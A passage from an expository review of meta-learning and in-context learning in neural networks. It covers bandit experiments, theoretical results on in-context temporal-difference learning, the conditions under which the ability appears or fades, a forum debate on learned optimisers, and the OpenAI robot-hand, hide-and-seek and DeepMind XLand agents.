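Mikulik and colleagues gave their bandit networks layers of 256 units and only 20 pulls per episode, and these networks matched an optimal agent built on Gittins indices. In earlier studies, the smaller DeepMind network and RL² had failed to match such an agent over longer episodes. Together, these results suggest that the theory is accurate when the task is small and the network has spare capacity. Mikulik and colleagues say that in more complex tasks, the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training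 may not converge to it.

### "Extremely basic RL theory"

In a 2020 post on an online AI safety forum, Adam Scholl summarised Botvinick's interview and the 2018 neuroscience paper. He took the findings as a fairly clear example of a learned optimiser, and as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce them. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

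Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher with a background in reinforcement learning, replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". He argued that the best policy in the bandit has to keep track of past rewards, and that nobody should be surprised when a reinforcement-learning algorithm finds a policy close to the best one. The result therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind about anything. Shah objected to treating a predictable result as news, but not to calling the network's behaviour learning or to saying that the learning takes place in its activations.

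Scholl asked why the researchers had been surprised if, as Shah claimed, anyone in the field would find the result obvious. Most of them were neuroscientists by training, but several had computer science degrees and nearly all had published on machine learning. Scholl also pointed out that the RL² paper describes its result in similar terms. Shah conceded that the researchers' surprise counted against his claim. But he read the RL² paper as a report on how to make a method work that didn't claim the outcome was unexpected. That reading fits what Duan and colleagues wrote about their goal.

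Another participant suggested that the network might be following a very simple rule, such as usually picking whichever option had recently given the most reward. The writer Gwern Branwen replied, citing Ortega and colleagues among others, that researchers in this area generally make a stronger claim. They say the network's memory holds the summary of the evidence that a Bayes-optimal agent would need.

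The two-pull game shows why observers can have trouble telling these possibilities apart. Staying after a win and switching after a loss is the Bayes-optimal policy there, and a network can carry it out by remembering a single bit. In longer games, this rule differs from the Bayes-optimal policy. A player who always switches after a loss will abandon an arm that has won ten times in a row and then lost once, while a Bayes-optimal player usually won't. The results of Mikulik and colleagues, published later that year, therefore support Gwern's account for small bandits.

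Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper on learned optimisers, agreed with Shah that the findings were no new evidence for such optimisers, because they concerned the network's behaviour, not its internal structure. He had voted for Scholl's post anyway, partly to encourage the forum to engage with academic research. His own paper had taken no position on whether existing systems were learned optimisers, since it is hard to tell whether a network is searching for solutions. He thought RL² was a closer candidate, though, than the work Scholl had described.

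Shah's first step is correct, and the formula for $J$ proves it for the two-pull game. His second step, that training will find a policy close to the best one, is much less certain. When pressed, he said that deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, that it often fails without heavy tuning, and that published results are mostly the successes. The many failed training runs in the photograph game support this. Someone who knew the theory could have predicted that a successful agent would adapt within the episode, but not how often training would succeed.

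The theory also doesn't determine which procedure the network learns to use. Counting wins and losses, looking up stored responses and searching through possible plans could all produce the same choices on the training tasks. Ortega's formula could even describe an agent that only identifies its task, because the formula weighs familiar tasks and blends the policies that suit them. One participant in the discussion made this point about bandits, where the agent only has to find out which familiar situation it is in. These procedures could behave very differently on tasks outside the training distribution.

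### Learning inside a single pass through the network

In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) tried to answer the question about procedures for one narrow case. (This is Jiuqi Wang, not the Jane Wang of the DeepMind studies.) They ask why ordinary reinforcement learning should produce weights that make a network behave like a learning algorithm. They find this result surprising, though it would not surprise them in a network trained to copy such an algorithm.

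The task is policy evaluation. The agent moves through a series of states under a fixed policy, without choosing its actions, and predicts the total future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. A standard method is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one. Suppose the agent predicts 10 from its current state, receives a reward of 1, and then predicts 12 from the state it reaches. If rewards lose a tenth of their value with every step, the first prediction should have been 1 + 0.9 · 12 = 11.8. The method raises the first prediction by a fraction of the error, 1.8.

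In an earlier paper, Jiuqi Wang and other co-authors had shown how a transformer can do this with frozen weights. Its context lists a series of moves, each with a description of the state, a description of the next state and the reward. A final entry describes the state whose value the network should predict. With one particular setting of the weights, each layer of the transformer carries out one round of temporal-difference learning on the whole list:

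$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_{i} \left(R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^{\top}\phi_{i+1} - w_l^{\top}\phi_i\right)\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the description of the $i$-th state as a list of numbers, $R_{i+1}$ is the reward that followed, and $\gamma$ is the discount, 0.9 in the example. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error. The numbers in $w_l$ turn a state's description into a prediction, and they start at zero. They exist only implicitly in the transformer's activations after layer $l$, not as weights. Each layer performs one round of learning, so a 30-layer network completes 30 rounds in a single pass from input to output. Nearly all of the transformer's weights are 0, and the rest are 1 or −1.

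The earlier paper had found that temporal-difference training on many random tasks led to this setting. It had also proved, for a single layer, that the setting belongs to a set of weights that training, on average, does not leave once it has entered. In 2025, Jiuqi Wang and colleagues proved two results about networks that apply the same layer repeatedly. As the number of layers grows without limit, the predictions approach the true values, and in the limit the setting becomes a global minimiser of the training loss, meaning that no other weights have a lower loss.

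The loss in that second result is the size of the average change that training would make to the weights, so a loss of zero means that training would, on average, leave them where they are. This could also happen if training were stuck at a poor solution, but the first result rules that out here because the predictions become exact. The proof works because the prediction error shrinks exponentially with each added layer, while the output's sensitivity to the weights grows only about as fast as the square of the number of layers.

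The researchers also proved the second result for another training method, called Monte Carlo, which compares each prediction with the rewards that followed and does not use the next prediction. They then trained 30-layer networks on 20,000 random tasks, 20 times with each method. On new tasks, the prediction error fell as the context grew. Averaged over the 20 runs, the final weights closely matched the predicted setting for both methods. So a network trained by Monte Carlo had acquired temporal-difference learning as its inner process, although its outer process never used it. Some runs could have ended at other settings without this showing in the average, but the match suggests that ordinary training can find the predicted one.

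The proof covers a much simpler system than a working agent. The system uses linear attention, a simplified version of the operation a transformer uses to relate the items in its context. The proof fixes many weights at zero in advance and assumes a context that lists every possible state with the exact odds of what comes next. It also covers only prediction, not the choice between exploring and collecting reward that makes bandits difficult. Other weight settings may have an equally low loss, and Jiuqi Wang and colleagues do not prove that training will reach the one in their proof.

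## The conditions under which the ability appears, fails to appear or fades

Theory and the early experiments suggest that learning to learn depends on memory, a series of related tasks and feedback that the agent can observe. The training algorithm may also need to credit actions for rewards that arrive much later.

### Removing one condition at a time

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, varied memory, the recurrence of tasks and delayed credit separately to find out when an agent would explore if its training objective included no bonus for exploring.

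The agent played the same task for a block of episodes. After each episode, a new task replaced the old one with probability $1/n$, so a block lasted $n$ episodes on average. One task was a three-armed bandit with one pull per episode. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in $t$ steps gave a reward of $1/t$, so shorter routes earned more.

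Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent's network from Llama 3.2 3B, a language model already trained on text, to estimate the value of each action. Its input was a limited number of recent tokens, the small units in which a language model receives text, recording the agent's actions, observations and rewards. The table shows total reward per block, on a scale where 0 is the average for random choice and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the task in advance.

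| Setting | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 30 episodes on average, 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Blocks of 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Blocks of 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Blocks of 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Blocks of 30, 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Blocks of 30, 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Blocks of 30, 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Blocks of 30, 32 tokens | −0.052 | no figure |
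| Blocks of 30, no credit for later episodes | no appreciable drop | 0.408 |

The ability depends on memory. With 32 tokens of context, the bandit agent did no better than random choice. The Frozen Lake agent lost most of its advantage at 256 tokens, because an episode there takes many steps and fills more of the context. In the bandit, 256 tokens worked at least as well as 1,024, so extra memory stopped helping at some point.

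The results for recurring tasks are harder to interpret. Shorter blocks leave an agent fewer pulls in which to profit from earlier ones, so a lower score doesn't prove that it has stopped exploring. With blocks of one episode, every bandit disappears after a single pull, so any agent would score near 0. The agent's score more than halved between blocks of 30 and blocks of 3, which Rentschler and Roberts interpret as a loss of exploration. But the score for Thompson sampling, which explores by design, fell even further over the same range, from 0.614 to 0.092.

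Rentschler and Roberts used a pretrained language model, which may already have been able to learn from its context and may have learned about slot machines and grid games from its training text. They did not train a network from random weights for comparison. Their agent also learned from recorded games with random actions, so it never had to seek out information during training. The experiment is good evidence about what a capable network needs to adapt within a task, but weaker evidence about how that ability first forms.

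They did not test visible feedback, and the best evidence for it is still the DeepMind bandit network without its reward input. The feedback doesn't have to be a reward. Hochreiter's networks, for example, learned from correct answers. Ortega and colleagues note that a designer has to supply the reward separately only if the agent's actions and observations don't already determine it. An agent that can see that it has reached the goal of a maze needs no separate reward signal.

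### Exploring without credit for later rewards

Rentschler and Roberts expected delayed credit to be necessary for exploration. To test this, they gave rewards from later episodes no weight in training. In the bandit task, the agent then learned to predict only the payout of the next pull, but it still explored.

The agent may have been doing something close to Thompson sampling. The network estimates the payout of each arm, and the agent picks the arm with the highest estimate. If the estimates were exact averages, the agent would have no reason to vary its choices. But a transformer's output can also shift with incidental details of its context, such as which pulls came up long ago. When the agent knows little about a bandit, its estimates for the three arms are close together, so a small shift can change which one is highest. As evidence builds up, one arm's estimate becomes clearly higher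 than the others, and small shifts no longer change the agent's choice.

To check this, Rentschler and Roberts ran the same bandit many times, each time first filling the context with different random episodes. The agent's choices varied widely between runs at first and became more uniform as it gained experience. This fits their explanation, but Thompson sampling also requires the variation to match how uncertain the agent should be, and the test didn't measure that. They acknowledge that the mechanism has no theoretical proof.

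Part of the effect may come from maximizing immediate reward. In the two-pull game, switching after a loss is the better choice even if only the next pull counts, and an agent that maximizes immediate reward will keep trying new arms as long as the old ones perform poorly. Delayed credit matters when the untried arm looks worse in the short run, as it did when the alternative was an arm known to win 52% of the time.

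In Frozen Lake, an agent often has to choose between using a route it knows and looking for a shorter one. Suppose it knows a ten-step route to the goal, which gives a reward of 0.1. Looking for a six-step route would probably lose it most of this episode's reward but would raise its reward to about 0.17 in every later episode of the block. If training doesn't count rewards from later episodes, the agent has no reason to look, which probably explains much of the drop from 0.670 to 0.408.

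### How many tasks are enough

A network trained on only a few tasks can memorize a solution to each. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues measured how many tasks a network needs before it learns to learn instead of memorizing.

The researchers made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by disguising the images differently for each task. They used a random formula to mix the pixels of every image and randomly reassigned the ten labels, so in one task every 3 might carry the label 7. A transformer received a sequence of disguised images and had to predict the label of each one before receiving the correct label together with the next image. The researchers compared its accuracy at the beginning and end of a sequence on disguises from training, on new disguises, and on disguised pictures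 of clothing.

When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them all and was right from the first image, so further examples brought no improvement. With more tasks, its accuracy rose over the sequence, but only for disguises it had trained on, because it was using the examples to identify the task. It needed at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks before it also improved on new disguises and on images of clothing.

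After 99 examples, networks trained on digits labelled 74% of digits and 62% of clothing pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, they reached only 19%. The learning carried over to a different kind of image but was weak on hard ones.

Learning also depended on the size of a network's working memory. An LSTM trained in the same way reached 25% on digits. When Kirsch and colleagues compared several network designs, those with the same amount of working memory learned about equally well, even with very different numbers of weights. A transformer has an advantage because its working memory grows with the length of its context.

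Training on more tasks did not always help within a fixed number of steps. The error often stayed almost flat for a long time before dropping sharply, in one case after about 35,000 steps, and the flat period was longer with more tasks. Some networks were still in this flat period when training ended at 50,000 steps. Using the same label arrangement for part of every training batch removed the delay. This gave the network something easy to memorise first, and general learning followed.

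*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied the same question on a problem whose best possible answers can be calculated. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers, $w$. The network saw up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight inputs $x$ and a result $y = w^\top x$ plus some noise, and had to predict each result from the examples before it. Training used a fixed set of $M$ tasks, drawn at random beforehand.

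A network could solve this in two ways. If it has memorised the training tasks, it can weigh each one by how well it fits the examples:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j\right)^2\right)$$

Or it can calculate the hidden numbers from the examples themselves, using a standard method called ridge regression:

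$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ and $y$ contain all the examples so far, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. For example, suppose each task is defined by a single hidden number $w$, the training tasks were $w = 0$ and $w = 1$, and the new task is $w = 2$. After one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, the list method gives almost exactly 1, the nearest training task, and it stays there however many such examples follow. Ridge regression gives 1.6 after one example and 1.95 after ten.

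With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the list method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. To find where this shift occurred, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more training data without adding tasks. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data made the network more like the list method and worse at new tasks. Above it, the extra data made the network more like ridge regression.

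The threshold depended on the set-up. For a smaller network it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training that network four times as long did not change it. The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the quantity of hidden numbers, from 8 to 16 to 32. Weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small during training, lowered the threshold but made the network less accurate. None of these figures can be applied to language models, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text.

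This result qualifies the Bayesian argument for why training produces learning. The list method is Bayes-optimal for the training tasks, so a network that performed as well as possible on them would have used it at every $M$. Above the threshold, the network could learn new tasks because training had not reached that optimum. A developer who knows only the training objective and the training tasks could therefore predict the wrong method.

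### When a fixed habit earns more

Even with memory, visible feedback and varied tasks, the best policy may be not to learn. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) demonstrated this in *Learning Not to Learn* with a bandit that has a safe arm, which always pays 0, and a risky arm. The risky arm's average payout, $\mu$, is drawn each episode from a normal distribution centred on −1 with spread $\sigma_p$. The risky arm is therefore usually worse, though less often as $\sigma_p$ grows. Individual payouts also vary around $\mu$.

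Suppose the agent tries the risky arm $n$ times in a lifetime of $T$ pulls and then settles on whichever arm looks better. Its expected total reward is

$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mu \, P(\hat{\mu} > 0)\right]$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after the trial pulls. Each trial costs 1 on average, and the second term is what the agent gains from knowing more.

If a single trial revealed $\mu$ exactly, the value of trying the risky arm would depend heavily on the spread. With a spread of 2, the risky arm is better in about 31% of episodes, and knowing $\mu$ raises the expected reward by about 0.40 per later pull. The agent recovers the trial's expected loss within three further pulls. With a spread of 0.5, the risky arm is better in only 2.3% of episodes, and the gain is about 0.004 per pull. Recovering the loss then takes some 236 further pulls, so an agent with a lifetime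 of 100 pulls should never try the risky arm. Noisy rewards make learning even less worthwhile, because the agent needs more trials to estimate $\mu$.

Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTM networks across many combinations of spread, noise and lifetime, and the networks largely behaved as this calculation predicts. Some explored and then chose, while others always took the safe arm. Near the boundary between these two strategies, chance also affected which one a network adopted. The researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights on a task where learning was slightly the better strategy. Some learned, and others never tried the risky arm. Far from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved alike.

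A second experiment used a 6-by-6 grid with three kinds of goal. The least valuable goal stayed in one place throughout training, while the two more valuable ones moved between episodes. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked straight to the fixed goal every time. Agents with longer lifetimes searched for the medium-value goal, and agents with the longest lifetimes searched for the most valuable one. Agents also did worse when their lifetime in the test differed from the one in training. An agent may therefore show no learning in a test, even with plenty of time, because learning was not worthwhile during its training.

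### How the ability can fade

Networks can also lose the ability after gaining it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each input contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one, which the network had to classify. Three of the labelled images showed the same character as the unlabelled one, so the network could copy their label. But each character kept its label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels and ignore the examples.

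To test whether the networks were relying on memorised labels, the researchers gave characters the labels 0 and 1 at random, which made memorised labels useless. The networks first became good at this test, then lost the ability with further training. Their error on the training task kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only that error would not have noticed the loss. An earlier study with the same set-up missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 training steps, while most of the new runs lasted for 50 million.

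In-context learning declined more slowly when the training data contained more characters, or when a few characters were common and many were rare, as words are in a language. An extreme imbalance prevented in-context learning from appearing. Making the network wider also helped, but making it deeper did not. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, worked best and stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained the network, although too strong a penalty brought the decline back.

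Raventós and colleagues saw a similar decline in their small networks. Below the diversity threshold, a network's predictions first moved towards ridge regression and later turned back towards the list method. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the time before this reversal. In both studies, keeping weights small favoured learning over memorising. Both also found the decline on tasks that the network could solve by memorising. Memorising does not work on a bandit whose payout rates change every episode, so these results give little reason to expect the same decline there.

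*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) later revised the account of what replaces in-context learning. It reproduced the decline in a transformer with only two layers and two labelled images per input. The final network had memorised which label belonged to each character but still relied on the input to narrow down the options. It did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from the input, but picked out the label when it was present, even next to the wrong image.

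The two methods competed, but they also shared part of the network. In-context learning appeared quickly only because the slower method was developing that shared part at the same time. This helps to explain why in-context learning appears at all, even though it is eventually lost in training. It no longer faded when one of the labelled images was identical to the image to be labelled, instead of a different drawing of the same character. This result fits the researchers' suspicion in 2023 that imperfect matches between images put in-context learning at a disadvantage.

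Neither study involved training a large language model. The 2023 paper suggests that natural language's large vocabulary and many rare words may delay the decline, which could explain why nobody had yet reported it in such models.

### Whether ordinary training already meets the conditions

Some AI-safety researchers think these conditions are so common that learning to learn should be the normal result of reinforcement learning. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post by the AI-safety company Conjecture, lists four conditions: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with past actions, a memory that lasts, and a range of tasks. According to the post, they make an inner learning process "pretty much inevitable in most interesting settings".

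The first two ingredients are common. In most games and robotics tasks, the agent can see what its actions do and whether they bring it closer to a reward. Capable agents often have memory because many tasks require it. Even an agent without internal memory can sometimes store information in its surroundings, though Conjecture concedes that this is harder to learn.

The last ingredient, a range of tasks, is more doubtful. In its post, Conjecture argues that a single maze already provides one because the agent may start from different positions, its memory may start in different states, and random variation in its choices means it can reach the same spot by different routes. Conjecture itself calls this argument "somewhat pedantic".

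Variation such as a random starting position makes learning useful only if it changes the best action in a way the agent can't see directly. If the agent can see where it is in a familiar maze, a random starting position changes its first move but gives it nothing new to learn. Its route to a junction doesn't change the way out, and a random starting state in its memory is noise it should ignore. Ortega and colleagues write that an agent trained in one maze will simply learn the solution to that maze, whereas training on many mazes produces a strategy for exploring new ones. Experiments on task diversity support this, since the networks needed to train on thousands of different tasks before they could learn new ones well.

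But Ortega and colleagues also describe how learning to learn could arise from a single source of data, which gives Conjecture's conclusion some support. If a predictor's memory has finitely many states and it reads one endless sequence, it must return to at least one of those states again and again. If the sequence is divided at each return, every piece begins with the predictor in the same state, but the source may be in a different state each time, so the pieces resemble episodes of different tasks. A predictor trained on a long enough stretch is therefore in effect training on many tasks.

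This is consistent with their remark about the maze. An agent that can store a whole maze has nothing left to find out, while a predictor that can't keep track of its source has to keep working out what the source is doing. The argument shows that a single source can create the conditions for learning to learn, but a given network may not develop the ability. Ortega and colleagues add that designers can't easily control what a network learns in this way, which they consider an open problem in AI safety.

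Conjecture acknowledges that its broad notion of a task blurs the line between an inner learning algorithm and an agent that "merely" adapts as it goes along. At one extreme, a thermostat only reacts to the current temperature, so it responds to 15 degrees today exactly as it did yesterday. An agent that finds a moved goal and returns to it does more, because its behaviour depends on what happened earlier in the episode. But it may be storing only one fact, the goal's new location, in memory that training had already set aside for it.

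Kirsch and colleagues rate a network separately on how much it improves as examples accumulate and on how well it copes with tasks unlike those in training. The agent with the moved goal improves after one discovery, but that alone is not evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar kind of task. Their own network, after training on thousands of disguised digit sets, kept improving over dozens of examples, even on pictures of clothing. Conjecture's conditions make the agent's kind of adaptation likely in ordinary training, but the experiments so far give much less reason to expect the kind that Kirsch's network showed.

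## Evidence from simulated worlds and a robot hand

Bandit problems and disguised digits are simple enough that researchers can count the tasks and often calculate the best strategy. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on messier problems that required them to move around or handle objects. In four of these projects, the agents did things that nobody had programmed. The evidence for an inner learning process is strongest in the two projects where researchers were trying to produce one.

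### A robot hand that adjusts to its cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand holding a Rubik's cube. Standard software worked out the moves needed to solve the puzzle, and the network had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

No simulation matches a real hand exactly. To deal with this, researchers often use domain randomization, training a network in many versions of the simulation that differ in properties such as friction and object size. If the versions vary enough, a network that works in all of them should also work in the real world. In OpenAI's earlier work, people chose the amount of variation by hand. Akkaya and colleagues introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR), which sets the amount during training.

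ADR gives each physical property $i$ a range, from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$. At first, the two ends are equal, so the network trains in a single simulation based on measurements of the real robot. From time to time, ADR sets one property to one end of its range, draws the others at random from their own ranges, and counts how many goals the network reaches. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, ADR moves that end outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, ADR moves it inwards. The rest of the time, the network trains on simulations drawn from the current ranges.

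The tasks therefore become more varied only as fast as the network can cope with them. Gravity ended up anywhere between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, and the cube between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres wide. The researchers summarise the variation over all $d$ properties in one number:

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

Adding about 0.69 to $H$ means that the typical range has doubled in width.

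Akkaya and colleagues say they designed ADR mainly because of a hypothesis about learning to learn. They hypothesised that a network with a memory should learn to adjust to whichever simulation it is in if the simulations vary too much for it to memorise a solution for each. They used an LSTM as the memory and describe their approach as directly based on RL². They use "meta-learning" in a fairly narrow sense here. The hand has one job, and the network has to find out how the current hand and cube behave. Its inputs were positions, angles and goals, but not reward, so it had to find this out from how things moved.

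To look for such learning, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times, each time bringing a different face to the top. The first flip took longest, and flip times then fell until they levelled off at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. The hand was also much more likely to fail in the first few flips than in later ones.

Some of that improvement could have come from the hand getting a better grip. In further trials, the researchers therefore disturbed the system after the 10th and 30th flips. In one version, they erased only the network's memory. The next flip took noticeably longer, and the hand then sped up again. The slowdown was much smaller than at the start of a trial because the cube already lay in a good position, so part of the original 1.6-second improvement had come from the grip. But a better grip can't explain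 why erasing the memory slowed the hand down.

In another version, the researchers left the memory alone and changed the physics. Flips again slowed and then recovered, but the hand was more likely to fail than after a memory wipe. Akkaya and colleagues think the network was choosing actions that suited the old physics. If so, its stored information about the earlier conditions made failure more likely than having no stored information.

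The researchers also disabled a randomly chosen joint partway through. Failures jumped, then became less frequent over the following flips, but the hand never quite did as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start. The researchers suggest that the network may have stored some information too firmly to revise it, or may have had fewer flips to adjust to the broken joint. A hand with a joint broken from the start kept improving over all 50 flips but never matched an intact one.

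The flip times come only from trials that reached all 50 flips. If every trial had been included, the harder simulations would have dropped out as the hand failed in them, leaving the easier ones, and even a network that learned nothing would have seemed to speed up. The restriction avoids this, but it means the times cover only trials that went well.

The researchers then tried to read the physical properties from the network's memory. They trained a small separate network to predict, from the LSTM's internal state, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, among other properties. At the start of a trial, it did little better than guessing. Within seconds, it was right more than 80% of the time about size, but only 50–60% of the time about weight. When it had to choose among eight size bands, its uncertainty started at 3 bits, which is pure guessing. It fell to about 2 bits, equivalent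 to four equally likely bands, and then stopped falling. Akkaya and colleagues take this to mean that the LSTM stored only as much information as it needed.

The researchers repeated the test on a simpler task, turning a plain block to one target position after another. The table compares four versions of the network. The results on the real hand are averages over ten attempts, each limited to 50 targets.

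| Variation in training | Typical width of a range, relative to the first row | Targets reached in a row, real hand | Accuracy of reading block size from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 | 1.4 | 68% |
| Medium | 2.1 | 3.2 | 75% |
| Large | 2.7 | 13.3 | 79% |
| Extra large | 3.3 | 16.0 | 83% |

Networks trained with more variation transferred better and held more information in memory. But each network had also trained for longer than the one above it, because the first three rows are snapshots of the same training run and the fourth comes from a longer run with more computing power. A fairer comparison is between the network in the third row and one that trained for as long on ranges chosen by people. On the real robot hand, the third-row network reached an average of 13.3 targets in a row, while the other reached 2.7.

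The best network for the Rubik's cube completed the 26 face turns of a full scramble in two of ten attempts on the real hand, and at least half the sequence in six. These attempts used a cube with built-in sensors; with cameras alone, the network never completed the sequence. The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which had happened in training. The hand still managed several moves each time, but they did not measure how well it performed. It also seemed to drop the cube more often early in an attempt, as expected if the network was still learning how the cube behaved. The researchers did not count those drops either, so the case for inner learning depends on the simulated trials.

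Akkaya and colleagues call the result "emergent meta-learning", meaning that nobody programmed it. But they wanted it, and they chose the network and training tasks to produce it. They also expected the pattern in the flip times, which they call "exactly what we predicted".

The hand also had less to learn than the word "learning" may suggest. It could already flip a cube and had to adjust that skill to a few unknown quantities. Because these quantities vary continuously, this goes somewhat beyond recognising one of a list of familiar tasks, but it is not evidence that the network could learn a different task.

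### New strategies in hide-and-seek

ADR makes training harder by changing the simulation, while in a competitive game, training gets harder as the opponents improve. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Whenever one team found a better strategy, the other faced a harder task. The researchers call this sequence of tasks an autocurriculum.

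The researchers identified six phases. At first, the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders then learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders responded by putting the ramps out of reach. The seekers then found that they could get on top of a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not known their simulation allowed. Finally, the hiders learned to lock the boxes in place before the seekers could use them.

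Nobody programmed these strategies, and the researchers did not foresee all of them. But they were hoping for some kind of complex behaviour, since they were studying what competition could produce.

The strategies are limited evidence of learning to learn, because the teams developed them over a very large number of games while the training algorithm was changing the agents' weights. By the end of training, a hider could build a shelter because its weights already contained the method. To show an inner learning process, the researchers would have had to freeze the weights and then observe an agent working out something new within a game, or improving at an unfamiliar game from one attempt to the next.

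Baker and colleagues tested whether the hide-and-seek agents' experience carried over to other tasks by fine-tuning the agents, or training their networks further, on those tasks. They compared them with agents that had started from random weights and with agents trained by intrinsic motivation, which rewards exploration. The results were mixed. A clear advantage would have met Thrun and Pratt's broad definition of learning to learn, but the learning would still have come from changes to the weights.

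### Trial and error in XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's XLand, a program that generates both three-dimensional worlds and the games played in them by one to three players. Each player's goal combines simple relations between things, such as holding a yellow sphere while standing near a black pyramid, or seeing an opponent without being seen. An agent receives its goal and a first-person view of the world. Over two minutes of play, it earns a point for every moment its goal is met, but it never receives those points as an input, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

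The agents trained on 700,000 different games. Because most random games are too easy or too hard to learn from, the program kept a game for training only if the agent was doing clearly better than random play but had not yet mastered it. It adjusted these criteria as the agents improved. In a test on one stage of training, leaving out this selection cut the score on the harder tasks by about 65%.

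Stooke and colleagues then tested the agents, without further training, on 11,746 combinations of games, worlds and other players that they had kept out of training. The final agent scored in about 95% of these, and the researchers found that the rest were impossible, for example because they required an opponent to pick something up. Meeting the goal for a single moment counted as scoring, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The agent could also play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which were not among its training games.

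The agent could score in a new game without learning anything while playing it. It receives its goal as an input, and it may already have general skills for finding objects, carrying them and following other players that work for many goals straight away. The researchers were mainly aiming for this immediate competence, which they call zero-shot generalisation. Two of their case studies suggest that the agent also learns during play.

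In one task, the agent had to arrange three cubes so that the black and yellow ones were both near the purple one but not near each other. The solution is a row with purple in the middle. The agent first pushed all three together. After about ten seconds, it looked at the result, in which black and yellow were too close, and started moving the cubes again. It kept rearranging and looking at them until, about 50 seconds in, it found a correct arrangement by chance and left the cubes alone.

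In the other, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp up, a situation that could not occur in training. It walked around looking at its surroundings and then began throwing objects. One slab landed leaning against the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place with a gadget and walked up.

Neither case requires much learning. An agent could behave this way by following a fixed rule of moving things around until the goal is met. Stooke and colleagues describe the cube episode as a possible "fallback" for when the agent can't solve a problem directly. They add that the throwing may have been a search for a hidden ramp or just a habit of stirring things up when stuck. To distinguish such a rule from learning, the researchers would need to check whether the agent avoided arrangements that had already failed, or solved the same puzzle faster the next time. They chose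 these episodes as illustrations and measured neither.

Trial and error requires, among other things, recognising a success, and there is good evidence that the network could do this. Researchers could tell from its activations whether its goal was currently met, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, even though the network receives no reward.

Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that the agent learned much about the world it was in. They gave it one goal for the first third of a longer episode and then switched to another. They compared it with an agent whose memory they erased at the switch, and the two did almost equally well. Stooke and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, since the old goal didn't confuse the agent. But the agent that kept its memory had already spent a while in that world and apparently gained nothing from it. Perhaps there was little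 to gain because the goals were so simple, each consisting of a single relation.

The agent's failures support the same conclusion. When an object lay on the far side of a chasm, the agent fell in and got stuck, because its training worlds had no places it couldn't escape. It could sometimes make one ramp but never the series of ramps it needed to climb several floors. In another game, it had to lead a second player, which followed it around, to a particular floor. It couldn't see the other player's goal, so it needed to experiment and watch how the player reacted, but it didn't. After half an hour of further training, it reliably solved an easier version of this game. The outer learning process could thus find a solution that the agent had not found while playing.

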